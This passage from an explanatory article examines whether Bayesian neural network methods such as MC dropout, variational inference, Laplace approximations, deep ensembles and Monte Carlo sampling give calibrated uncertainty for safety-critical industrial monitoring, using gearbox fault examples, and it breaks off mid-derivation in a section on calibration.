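# Bayesian deep active learning and uncertainty estimates for safety-critical industrial AI

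## The claim and the terms it rests on

Bayesian deep active learning is a way of training neural networks when examples are plentiful but correct labels are hard to get. It combines Bayesian inference with active learning. Bayesian inference replaces a single best setting of a model's parameters with a probability distribution over possible settings, and the spread of that distribution measures how uncertain the parameters remain given the data. Active learning uses such a measure to choose which examples a person should label next. The lecture *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* traces the combination back to Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 to judge an experiment by the information it yields, and to David MacKay, who applied the idea to neural networks in 1992. The same measure might also show industrial engineers when to distrust a model in service, which matters because a wrong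 prediction can injure people in some plants.

An accelerometer on the casing of an industrial gearbox takes thousands of vibration readings a second, day and night, so the operator soon has more data than anyone could look through. Labels are much harder to get. To find out whether a given minute of vibration came from a sound gearbox or a failing one, someone has to pay a specialist to study the signal, or stop the machine and open it up. Nearly every minute also comes from a sound gearbox, because operators maintain gearboxes so that they don't fail. Clarkson, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, describe the same shortage in structural health monitoring, the use of sensors to detect damage in structures, where the scarcity of paired measurements and labels hampers ordinary supervised training.

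### What a softmax score measures

A standard network for the gearbox would take in a stretch of vibration data and return a score for each condition in its training data: healthy, worn bearing and misaligned shaft. The final step is the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total. The outputs are positive and add up to one, for example 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, so people tend to read them as probabilities.

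A network's softmax output comes from a single fixed set of weights. A different set might fit the training data just as well and give 0.40 where the first gave 0.92 for the same input. The softmax output doesn't show how far other defensible estimates would differ from it.

The problem gets worse when the gearbox develops a fault that no training record contains, such as a cracked gear tooth. The network has no output for "none of these", so its scores for the three familiar conditions still add up to one. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Technical University of Denmark, 2026) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that returns an answer even for a picture of a pizza.

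A record far from all the training data can still get a high top score. With two classes, the softmax score depends only on the difference d between the raw scores and equals 1/(1 + e^−d), so a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%. Such a record can easily produce a large difference. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) explains that distance from the boundary between two classes is a fair guide to confidence where training data are dense, because the boundary there runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where there are no training data, the model's built-in assumptions determine where the boundary lies, so a high score means little.

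Softmax scores can match observed frequencies quite well on records that resemble the training records. But the score alone is not a reliable sign of whether a new record resembles them.

### Fifty inspected parts

The Bayesian alternative is easiest to understand without a neural network. Suppose an inspector opens 50 gears of one type and finds no faults. The observed fault rate is zero, but the true rate could still be higher.

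A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity before the data come in. A uniform prior, under which every fault rate between 0 and 100% is equally plausible, is enough here. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown. If the fault rate is p and the gears fail independently, the chance of 50 sound gears is (1 − p)^50. That chance is about 60% for a fault rate of 1%, but only about 1 in 200 for a rate of 10%. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, the distribution over the unknown after taking the data into account.

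The posterior here is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each faulty gear adds one to a and each sound gear adds one to b, so 50 sound gears and no faulty ones give a posterior of Beta(1, 51). Its mean is 1/52, or about 1.9%. The posterior probability that the fault rate exceeds u is (1 − u)^51, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives u ≈ 5.7%. This is the 95% upper credible bound, and the range from 0 to 5.7% is a 95% credible interval. Given the model and the prior, there is a 95% probability that the fault rate lies in that range.

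The upper bound depends heavily on both the prior and the model. An engineer with long records of similar gears might start from Beta(1, 999), whose mean is 0.1%. The same 50 gears then lead to Beta(1, 1049) and an upper bound of about 0.29%, roughly twenty times lower than the bound from Beta(1, 51). Both calculations are correct. The model matters just as much. If the 50 gears all came from one good batch of steel and the supplier then changes the steel, Beta(1, 51) does not change, even though the new gears may fail at a different rate.

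A credible prediction is one whose stated uncertainty somebody has checked against evidence from the intended conditions of use. A credible interval alone does not meet that standard, because its calculation cannot reveal whether its assumptions hold in those conditions. For the gears, a check would mean opening later ones from the batches and machines that the plant will run. If 80 of the next 1,000 were faulty, the inspector should suspect the assumptions before blaming bad luck, because under Beta(1, 51) a rate of 8% or more had a probability of about 1.4%.

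### From a fault rate to a network's weights

In a neural network the unknown is the whole set of weights, θ, and the training data D take the place of the inspected gears. The rule, Bayes' theorem, is the same:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left side is the posterior, and the right side contains the likelihood, the prior and a rescaling term p(D). For the gears, the rescaling took one line of algebra. For a network, it would require adding up contributions from every possible setting of perhaps millions of weights. Nobody can do this exactly, so practitioners use an approximate posterior that they can compute.

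To make a prediction for a new input x, the Bayesian method averages the outputs of all the weight settings, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This average is the predictive distribution. *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* proves that no other prediction does better in expectation if the true model is among those under consideration and the prior matches the modeller's actual beliefs. Both assumptions are hard to defend for a deep network, the second because nobody holds considered beliefs about each of its millions of weights.

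The average alone does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, a distinction on which the whole subject depends. Suppose two weight settings are equally probable after training. For one vibration record, the first setting gives a 95% chance of a fault and the second gives 5%. For another record, both give 50%. The average is 50% in each case. Because the settings disagree on the first record, a label for it would help to decide between them. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge and that more data or a better model could reduce it. The uncertainty about the second record is aleatoric. It comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome and remains however many such records the operator collects.

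The gear example involves both kinds of uncertainty. The width of Beta(1, 51) is epistemic, and 450 more sound gears would lower the upper bound from 5.7% to about 0.6%. But an inspector who knew the rate was exactly 2% still could not tell whether the next gear would be bad, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. The split also depends on which measurements are available. Two faults may produce similar signals at one accelerometer and quite different signals at another mounted elsewhere, so a second sensor can resolve an ambiguity that more data from the first could not.

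Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the records to which a monitor assigns a 10% chance of a fault, about 10% should come from faulty gearboxes. Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together, so a single correct or incorrect prediction cannot establish it.

Active learning uses the uncertainty to choose which records to label. In the pool-based form, the operator begins with a few labelled records and a large unlabelled pool. The network trains on the labelled set, and an acquisition function then ranks the pool by scoring how useful each label would be. The specialist labels the top few records, the network trains again on the enlarged set, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough. For a Bayesian network, a natural score is the disagreement between weight settings, which is the idea behind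 BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). With such a score, the specialist labels the record on which the two settings gave 95% and 5%, while the record on which both gave 50% stays in the pool.

### The argument in four steps

The case for using all this on dangerous machinery comes down to a chain of claims:

1. Approximate Bayesian methods give a neural network calibrated uncertainty.
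2. The epistemic part of that uncertainty shows where new labels would help.
3. In service, the same uncertainty shows when not to rely on the model.
4. A model with these properties therefore suits safety-critical work.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A monitor that gives every record a 2% chance of a fault is perfectly calibrated if 2% of the records come from faulty gearboxes, but it is useless for choosing which record to label. Similarly, a network's overall probability could be well calibrated even if its split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is badly wrong.

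Choosing which records to label tolerates more error in the uncertainty estimates than deciding when to trust a model. For labelling, only the order of the records matters, and a poor order wastes some of the specialist's time. To decide whether a gearbox should keep running, the operator needs the size of the uncertainty to be right, including for faults that nobody has seen yet. Even an accurate estimate helps only if there is a safe action to take when uncertainty is high. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that handing a doubtful case to a person works only where there is time. A system that acts within milliseconds needs something closer to a dead man's switch.

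### Who has made the case

The link between safety and uncertainty comes from general engineering. Varshney applied it to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) and developed it with Alemzadeh. They follow earlier work by Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson in defining safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty, in their sense, means that the probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

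Ordinary training deals with the first and neglects the second, because it minimises the average error on a sample of past data. Those data may come from different conditions than the ones ahead, or may include no examples from large regions of the input space. A low average error is also less reassuring for a plant, which may have only half a dozen gearboxes, than for an advertising system that makes billions of predictions and can tolerate some mistakes.

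This is good support for the goal of Bayesian deep learning but rather weaker support for the method. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability, but they decline to do so. A posterior over weights does express it that way. Their remedies, which include interpretable models, safety margins, an option to reject a case, and audits, don't depend on such a posterior.

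McAllister, Gal and colleagues argue directly for the method in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017). They start from the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, in which the perception software confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky and passed the error on to the planning software. They propose that every component be a Bayesian network that passes on probabilities instead of hard decisions. In their main example, a car approaches a junction and fails to detect that an oncoming vehicle is signalling a turn. A conventional system discards the uncertainty and crashes, while a Bayesian system avoids the collision by including that uncertainty in the driving decision.

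That scenario is hypothetical, and the paper does not test whether a Bayesian component would have flagged the trailer. McAllister and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity", meaning how close a new situation is to earlier ones, which is what an operator would want to know when the system is in service. They concede that existing approximations can understate the uncertainty and that the model may be wrong, and they call for calibration checks on the components.

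The industrial version of the argument comes from DNV, a Norwegian assurance and risk-management company with long experience in shipping and energy. In its position paper *AI + Safety* (2018), DNV prefers methods that treat uncertainty rigorously and gives Bayesian methods as an example. Its research project *Probabilistic machine learning for safety-critical applications* adds active learning, on the grounds that relevant data are scarce, so a system should choose the right questions or the best experiments.

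DNV does not think that data will be enough, however. It gives the example of predicting how far a golf drive would travel on the Moon, which can be done with the equations of flight but not with records of past tournaments. So the project builds physical knowledge into the model, such as the rule that stronger material means higher capacity. DNV has a commercial interest in the field and mentions the "significant market potential" on the project page. By March 2026, it had shifted its emphasis to the system around the model. When it announced new research on assurance, it asked for structured arguments that tie each safety claim to evidence, and for monitoring throughout a system's life (DNV, 2026). The announcement does not single out any kind of learning algorithm.

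The broadest statement of the claim is *Position* (Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers. It says that Bayesian deep learning can help to meet the need for "safety-critical decision-making algorithms that can reliably assess uncertainties". It names both uses discussed here, deferring to a human expert when uncertainty is high and choosing the most informative examples to label. In Helmholtz Munich's interview *Building Reliable AI* (2024), co-author Vincent Fortuin gave the medical example of a system that meets an unusual patient and could abstain, leaving the decision to an experienced clinician.

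In the same paper, Papamarkou and colleagues write that adoption has been slow. They count it among the most important unsolved problems to show that the methods work in the real world with little computation, or at least with practical efficiency. In the Danish thesis, a researcher who works on these methods writes that at large scale the field "over-promises but under-delivers", and attributes this to a trade-off in the approximate posterior. A rich distribution over the weights takes too much computation, while one that is too simple has little or no advantage over an ordinary network.

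## How a neural network is given an approximate posterior

The posterior over a network's weights can't be computed exactly because of the rescaling term p(D). To estimate that term for the gears, the inspector could try 100 possible fault rates and add up the results. For the same resolution, a network with two weights would need 100 × 100 combinations, and a network with a million weights would need 100 to the power of a million. The term can't be worked out algebraically either, because the weights act through many layers of nonlinear functions. The posterior also has many separate peaks, because swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same.

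An operator doesn't need the whole posterior, though. A prediction is an average over it, and a sample is enough to estimate an average. If w_1, …, w_T are T weight settings drawn from the posterior, or from an approximate posterior, then

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/T) Σ p(y | x, w_t)

The computer runs the same vibration record through the network T times, with different weights each time, and averages the softmax outputs. The disagreement among the T outputs is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

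This estimate can be wrong because the sample is too small or because the weights are drawn from the wrong distribution. Suppose half of the weight settings give a record a 95% chance of a fault and the other half give it 5%, so the average is 50%. The estimate of that average is typically off by about 14 percentage points with T = 10 and by about 1.4 with T = 1,000. A larger sample does not correct the error from using the wrong distribution. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain the weights w_t.

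### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorising their training data. At each training step, every neuron in certain layers has some probability, say 0.1, of its output being set to zero. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The network then gives a slightly different output each time it processes the same record, and each pattern of zeroed neurons counts as one draw w_t.

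Dropout leaves the training procedure unchanged, which *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes as its main advantage over the alternatives. The operator stores one set of weights and the dropout rate, but each prediction takes T passes instead of one. Gal and Ghahramani noted that the passes can run at the same time, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that small hardware may not allow this, and a gearbox monitor is likely to run on such hardware. Dropout is still the least demanding method to adopt, and the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) introduces it to engineers as a way around the "prohibitive computational cost" of other Bayesian methods.

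### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation problem. It starts from a family of simple distributions q and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own Gaussian with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and all the weights are independent of each other. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

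ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term rewards weight settings that fit the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log q(w)/p(w) and penalises q for moving away from the prior. The ELBO equals log p(D) minus the divergence between q and the true posterior. Since p(D) is the same for every q, raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior, and there is no need to compute p(D).

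According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Graves (2011) and Blundell and colleagues (2015) made this practical for neural networks. Each training step draws every weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and then adjusts μ and σ by gradient descent. The operator stores two numbers per weight instead of one, and each prediction requires drawing the weights T times and running the network once per draw.

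The independence assumption can make uncertainty estimates much too small. If the training data fix the sum of two weights but not how it splits between them, the posterior is a long, thin, diagonal ridge. A mean-field Gaussian cannot align with the diagonal, and the divergence heavily penalises putting probability off the ridge, so the Gaussian shrinks to fit across the narrow width. If the correlation between the weights is −0.99, the best mean-field fit gives each weight about one seventh of its true standard deviation. This does little harm for records like those in the training set, which depend on the sum. For a new kind of record that depends on the difference between the weights, the standard deviation is ten times too small.

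### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network, whose weights are at or near a peak of the posterior. It uses second derivatives to measure how sharply the posterior falls away from the peak in each direction, then fits a Gaussian with the same peak and curvature.

This approximation can miss a long tail in the posterior. Suppose the inspector had found two faulty gears among the 50. The posterior is then Beta(3, 49), which peaks at a fault rate of 4%. The Gaussian with the same peak and curvature has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points, so its 95% upper bound is 8.6%, while the exact bound is 11.8%. The Gaussian also puts about 7% of its probability on negative fault rates. It underestimates the upper bound because the curvature at the peak doesn't depend on the long right tail, which contains the high fault rates a safety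 engineer would worry about.

For a network with a million weights, the curvature matrix has a trillion entries, or about four terabytes, so practitioners keep only part of it. The last-layer version treats the final layer's weights as uncertain and all the others as fixed. If a gearbox network condenses each record into 100 features and then scores three conditions, the final layer has 303 parameters and the matrix has fewer than 100,000 entries. This takes little enough computation to add to a network already in service. But if the earlier layers map a cracked tooth's vibration to the same 100 features as a healthy gearbox's, the last layer will give both records the same confidence.

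To make a prediction, the operator either draws weights from the Gaussian and averages the predictions as before, or treats the network as linear near the peak and calculates the spread of the raw scores directly. The linear method avoids repeated passes but needs the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. An engineer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, stores them all, and averages their predictions. The method has no explicit posterior. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) states that ensembles are widely regarded as the empirical state of the art and that they need no special loss function or extra tuning.

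Training, storing and running ten networks takes ten times the computation and storage of one. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a study of neural networks in fluid dynamics, identifies the main difficulty as keeping the networks different from one another. They can learn nearly the same function, and their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right.

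### Sampling by Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through the space of weights so that the time they spend in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. They compare weight settings by the ratio of their posterior densities, so p(D) cancels out.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the network's current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are regions of high probability. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for numerical error. With unlimited time, the draws come from the exact posterior, but every step requires a gradient over the whole training set.

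Stochastic-gradient versions, which began with Welling and Teh in 2011, estimate the gradient from a small batch of records and add a measured amount of noise. They usually skip the accept-or-reject step, so they need far less computation but introduce some bias. In both versions, the operator stores the sampled weight settings, often hundreds, and runs each new record through all of them.

| Method | Training cost | Prediction cost | Known failure |
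|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | T passes | Uncertainty may not rise where data are missing |
| Mean-field variational inference | One run with twice the parameters | T passes | Ignores correlations between weights, so often too confident |
| Laplace approximation | One ordinary run plus the curvature | T passes, or one pass plus derivatives | Describes a single peak; heavy memory use |
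| Last-layer Laplace | One ordinary run plus a small matrix | Close to one pass | Treats all earlier layers as certain |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | M ordinary runs | M passes | Members may converge on similar functions |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many thousands of ordinary runs for an image network | One pass per stored sample | Too expensive for most uses; can still miss regions |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo | From about two ordinary runs upwards | One pass per stored sample | Batch noise and skipped corrections bias the draws |

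### Whether dropout and ensembles are Bayesian

Gal and Ghahramani justified dropout as a form of variational inference. In their account, training with dropout fits an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A deep Gaussian process stacks several of them.

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) argues that MC dropout gives a poor approximate posterior. The distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, one for each pattern of silenced neurons, so two neurons give four settings. Training can only move the one underlying set of weights. The distribution has several peaks whether or not the true posterior does, and its width depends on a dropout rate chosen by hand. On this view, dropout is closer to a point estimate under a prior that favours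 sparse networks.

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) cite a more practical objection from Ian Osband and colleagues, that dropout's uncertainty in a linear model does not shrink as the dataset grows. For the gears, that would be like getting the same upper bound from 500 sound gears as from 50. The objection assumes a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on large weights, and Foong and colleagues note that the theory behind dropout requires the penalty to weaken as data accumulate. Anyone who leaves both settings at their defaults gets the behaviour Osband and colleagues described.

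Ensembles were not originally presented as Bayesian, but later papers have interpreted them that way. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that separately trained networks settle on different peaks of the posterior, so averaging their predictions covers more of it than a Gaussian around one peak. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states that this interpretation assumes the posterior can be replaced with a set of spikes at its local peaks. However, an ensemble counts every member equally, whereas a true posterior would weight each peak by the probability around it.

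*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that an ensemble is exactly equivalent to a Bayesian neural network whose prior is chosen to make the training data as probable as possible. This is correct, but a prior that can take any shape will put all its probability on the weight settings that fit best, so it no longer expresses anything the engineer knew beforehand. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, call ensembles a strong baseline but say they are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

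The proof that Bayesian averaging gives the best expected prediction applies to the exact posterior, which none of these methods produces. For an operator, how far each method departs from the exact posterior, and in which situations, matters more than what it is called.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

Suppose the gearbox has run only at low and high loads, and the operators now want to run it at medium load. There are no records at medium load, so the network should be less certain there than at low or high load.

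Foong and colleagues proved that some approximate posteriors cannot behave this way. Their theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The output is f(x) = Σ v_i ψ(a_i(x)) + b, where a_i(x) is the input to neuron i, ψ(a) = max(0, a), and the v_i are the output weights. If the output weights are independent and the first layer is fixed, as in the standard form of dropout, the variance is

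Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[v_i] ψ(a_i(x))² + Var[b]

Each term in the sum is flat on one side and rises as a square on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is also convex, and between any two points a convex function never rises above the larger of its values at those points. The dropout network therefore cannot be more uncertain at medium load than at the more uncertain of the two ends.

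For mean-field posteriors the first layer is random too, and the bound is looser: the variance in between is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. This bound holds only on certain lines, such as those through the origin of the input space, and only at points closer to the origin than both ends. Engineers usually centre their data, so the origin often falls in such a gap. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both loads, it can be at most 0.1 in between with dropout and about 0.14 with mean-field. The bound therefore does not rule out slightly more uncertainty in the gap than at the ends for mean-field, although people sometimes summarise the result as ruling this out for both methods.

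A better optimiser or prior can't remove these limits, because they follow from the form of the approximation. The exact posterior doesn't have them. On a small problem with two clusters of points, Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and computed the exact posterior for an infinitely wide version of the network, which is a Gaussian process. The two results agreed almost perfectly, and both showed clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters.

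Adding a second hidden layer removes this limit in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that a wide enough network with two hidden layers can match any continuous pattern of means and variances, with either mean-field or dropout, although for dropout this fails at any depth if the inputs are dropped too. But training did not find those solutions. Between the clusters, the trained networks' standard deviations were often about ten times smaller than the Gaussian process gave, and more layers did not help. Even when mean-field training started from a network that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed it, which suggests that the training objective is at least part of the problem. In a later test on ship propulsion data, one-hidden-layer networks of both types learned less from the labels they selected than from random ones.

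A more recent comparison found much the same for dropout. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested dropout against a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network on a problem with a known answer. They generated 15, 50 or 150 training points from a wavy one-dimensional curve, with none between −0.5 and 0.5, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. Both networks had two hidden layers. The dropout network had 32 neurons in each layer and a dropout rate of 0.15. For the Bayesian network, the team sampled the weights with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

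The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout intervals stayed about the same width everywhere. The team found the same difference between dropout and the Gaussian process in a two-dimensional version with a hole in the middle of the data, where they did not run the Bayesian network. They trained the dropout network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500 so that both would fit the training region equally well. In the hole, the dropout network made large errors, but its uncertainty estimates did not increase.

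Averaging dropout networks trained from several random starts restored some of the missing interval width in one dimension, because the networks disagreed most where data were scarce. But this is an ensemble, so it requires training several networks. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects dropout altogether, and their evidence comes from toy curves and one main dropout setting. The dropout and Bayesian networks also used different activation functions, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of dropout. Still, if a monitor cannot widen its intervals over a gap in a one-dimensional curve, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a plant with dozens of sensors.

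### Sharpened posteriors that predict better

So far the complaint has been that approximations differ from the true posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, asked whether the true posterior is worth approximating at all. They used stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo to sample from a family of altered posteriors

p_τ(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/τ)

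where τ is a temperature. At τ = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower than the data justify. For the 50 sound gears, τ = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every gear ten times, and the upper credible bound falls from 5.7% to 0.6% without a single extra inspection.

Lowering the temperature below 1 improved predictions, although departing from the true posterior should make them worse. Wenzel and colleagues trained a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and a text network on film reviews. On the photographs, accuracy improved as the temperature fell below 0.1, and the gain persisted down to 0.0001. On the reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. At τ = 1, the Bayesian average did worse than a single network with ordinary training. Calibration on the photographs also improved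 at low temperatures, so the higher accuracy did not come with greater overconfidence.

The team then looked for the cause. Their diagnostics indicated that the sampler was accurate, and on small networks it agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Changing the batch size made no real difference. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because weights drawn at random from it produced networks that put nearly all images into the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing any data. Yet widening or narrowing the prior did not remove the effect, and the paper does not determine the cause.

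In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds flipped or shifted copies of the training images. They found no cold posterior effect in Wenzel's code with augmentation switched off. On the film reviews, τ = 1 gave the best accuracy of any temperature they tried. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites work that built augmentation into the likelihood properly and still found the effect.

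Another explanation, from Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, is that common priors assume labels are noisier than they are in carefully checked academic datasets, and a cold posterior makes up for that. If they are right, a temperature tuned on cleanly labelled photographs could be quite wrong for a plant where two specialists often disagree about the same vibration record. The explanations can all be partly true, but an engineer would still have to test any temperature before using it.

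### A reference posterior at great expense

Izmailov and colleagues also carried out the most thorough test so far of how closely the less computationally demanding methods approximate the posterior. They ran full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer image network, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample on CIFAR-10 took 70,248 small steps, and every step needed a gradient over all 40,960 training images. Three chains, each with 50 discarded samples and 240 kept ones, required over 60 million passes through the training set. Wenzel's team trained its ordinary comparison network with 200 passes, so the same number of passes would train about 300,000 ordinary networks. Izmailov and colleagues do not recommend the method for practical use.

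The samples served as the reference for evaluating methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method picks the same class as the reference. Total variation is the average amount of probability that a method places on different classes than the reference does, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
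| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Basic stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble came much closer to the reference than mean-field inference did, although only mean-field inference has an explicit Bayesian derivation. This is the best evidence for counting ensembles as approximate posteriors. However, the ensemble had 50 members, and practitioners often use five or ten.

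Being close to the posterior did not guarantee good calibration. On the same test images, the ensemble and the mean-field network had the best-calibrated probabilities, while the Hamiltonian samples were somewhat underconfident. The Hamiltonian samples were also less accurate than most of the methods that need less computation when the images were artificially corrupted, which is a form of distribution shift.

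Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation because it does not fit cleanly into Bayes' theorem. Wenzel's ordinary network, trained with augmentation on a slightly larger dataset, reached 92.2% accuracy, higher than any accuracy in the table. An engineer who gives up augmentation to get a proper posterior may lose more accuracy than the posterior adds.

The reference isn't exact either. One chain disagreed with the other two on 6% of images. The team's convergence checks gave good results for the predictions but showed that the chains had not fully explored the space of weights. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples and found that the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. This suggests that each chain had settled in its own region of the weight space.

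### Cheaper sampling and pretrained models

Sommer and Rügamer argue that computing time is largely no longer a problem for sampling. They say that once ordinary training has found a good starting point for each chain, sampling takes about as long as the training did, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. On a small aerofoil dataset, with a network of three 16-neuron layers, an ensemble needed 35 members to match one chain of 1,000 samples, and took longer.

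The position paper also collects results from larger networks. With 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10, sampling raised the typical probability on the correct class from 74% for an ensemble to 77%. With 22 million weights on another image set, it rose from 37% to 46%, with no change in accuracy. Advocates picked these examples, some from their own work, so the results show that sampling can do better at this scale, but not how often it does.

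A thousand sampled copies of an 11-million-weight network take up about 45 gigabytes, and every prediction requires running all of them. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that storage is an unsolved problem and call for research on distilling the samples into something smaller. A plant operator would have to wait for that research, or keep only a few samples and accept a rougher average.

Another approach is to treat fewer weights as uncertain. Many engineers now start from a large pretrained model and adapt it to their task with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The pretrained weight matrix W_0 stays frozen, and training adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W_0 has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, A and B together have 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. Bayesian versions put an approximate posterior over A, B or both, using the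 same families of methods as before. BLoB, for example, applies mean-field variational inference to A. All of these versions treat W_0 as certain, so they leave out uncertainty about what the pretrained model learned.

Training can require little extra computation. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, report using about 1.2 times the computation of ordinary LoRA and reducing calibration error by up to 84%, on models with up to 30 billion weights. Most of the extra computation is usually needed for prediction. *BaLoRA* (2026) merges the average correction into the pretrained weights, so the mean prediction needs no extra computation, but the merged weights alone no longer give the spread.

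*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison that looks independent, although four of its five authors also developed ScalaBL, one of the methods it favours. It tests dropout, ensembles, Laplace and several newer methods on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The sampling methods used ten passes per prediction and were all much slower than a single network. Laplace needed far more memory than the other methods as models grew.

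On the question-answering data from earlier papers, temperature scaling did about as well as the Bayesian methods and needed only one pass per prediction. It divides a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use it for temperature scaling.

The Bayesian methods were worth using when labelled examples were few. On a reasoning task with training sets of several sizes, they gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary fine-tuning when the set was small, but the advantage disappeared as the set grew. This is encouraging for industrial monitoring, where labelled sets are also small, but the benchmark consists of text and image questions and has no sensor data.

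## When stated probabilities match observed frequencies

Results for temperature scaling show that a network can be well calibrated without a posterior. Advocates of Bayesian methods claim that a Bayesian model should be calibrated from the start, without a validation set to correct it. This has been proved for exact posteriors, but calibration can fail when the proof's assumptions do not hold.

### Calibration as an average over the prior

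Suppose a company runs thousands of machines whose fault rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the uniform prior assumes. An inspector checks 50 gears from each. About one machine in 51 yields no faults, so out of 5,304 machines, about 104 yield none. For each of these, the posterior is Beta(1, 51), which gives the next gear a 1 in 52 chance of being faulty. On average, two of the 104 machines will have a faulty 51st gear, which matches that probability.

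The general proof takes one line. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let Q = E[Y | D] be the probability that the exact Bayesian model gives after seeing the data D. If the unknown quantity follows the prior, and the data and the outcome follow the likelihood, then

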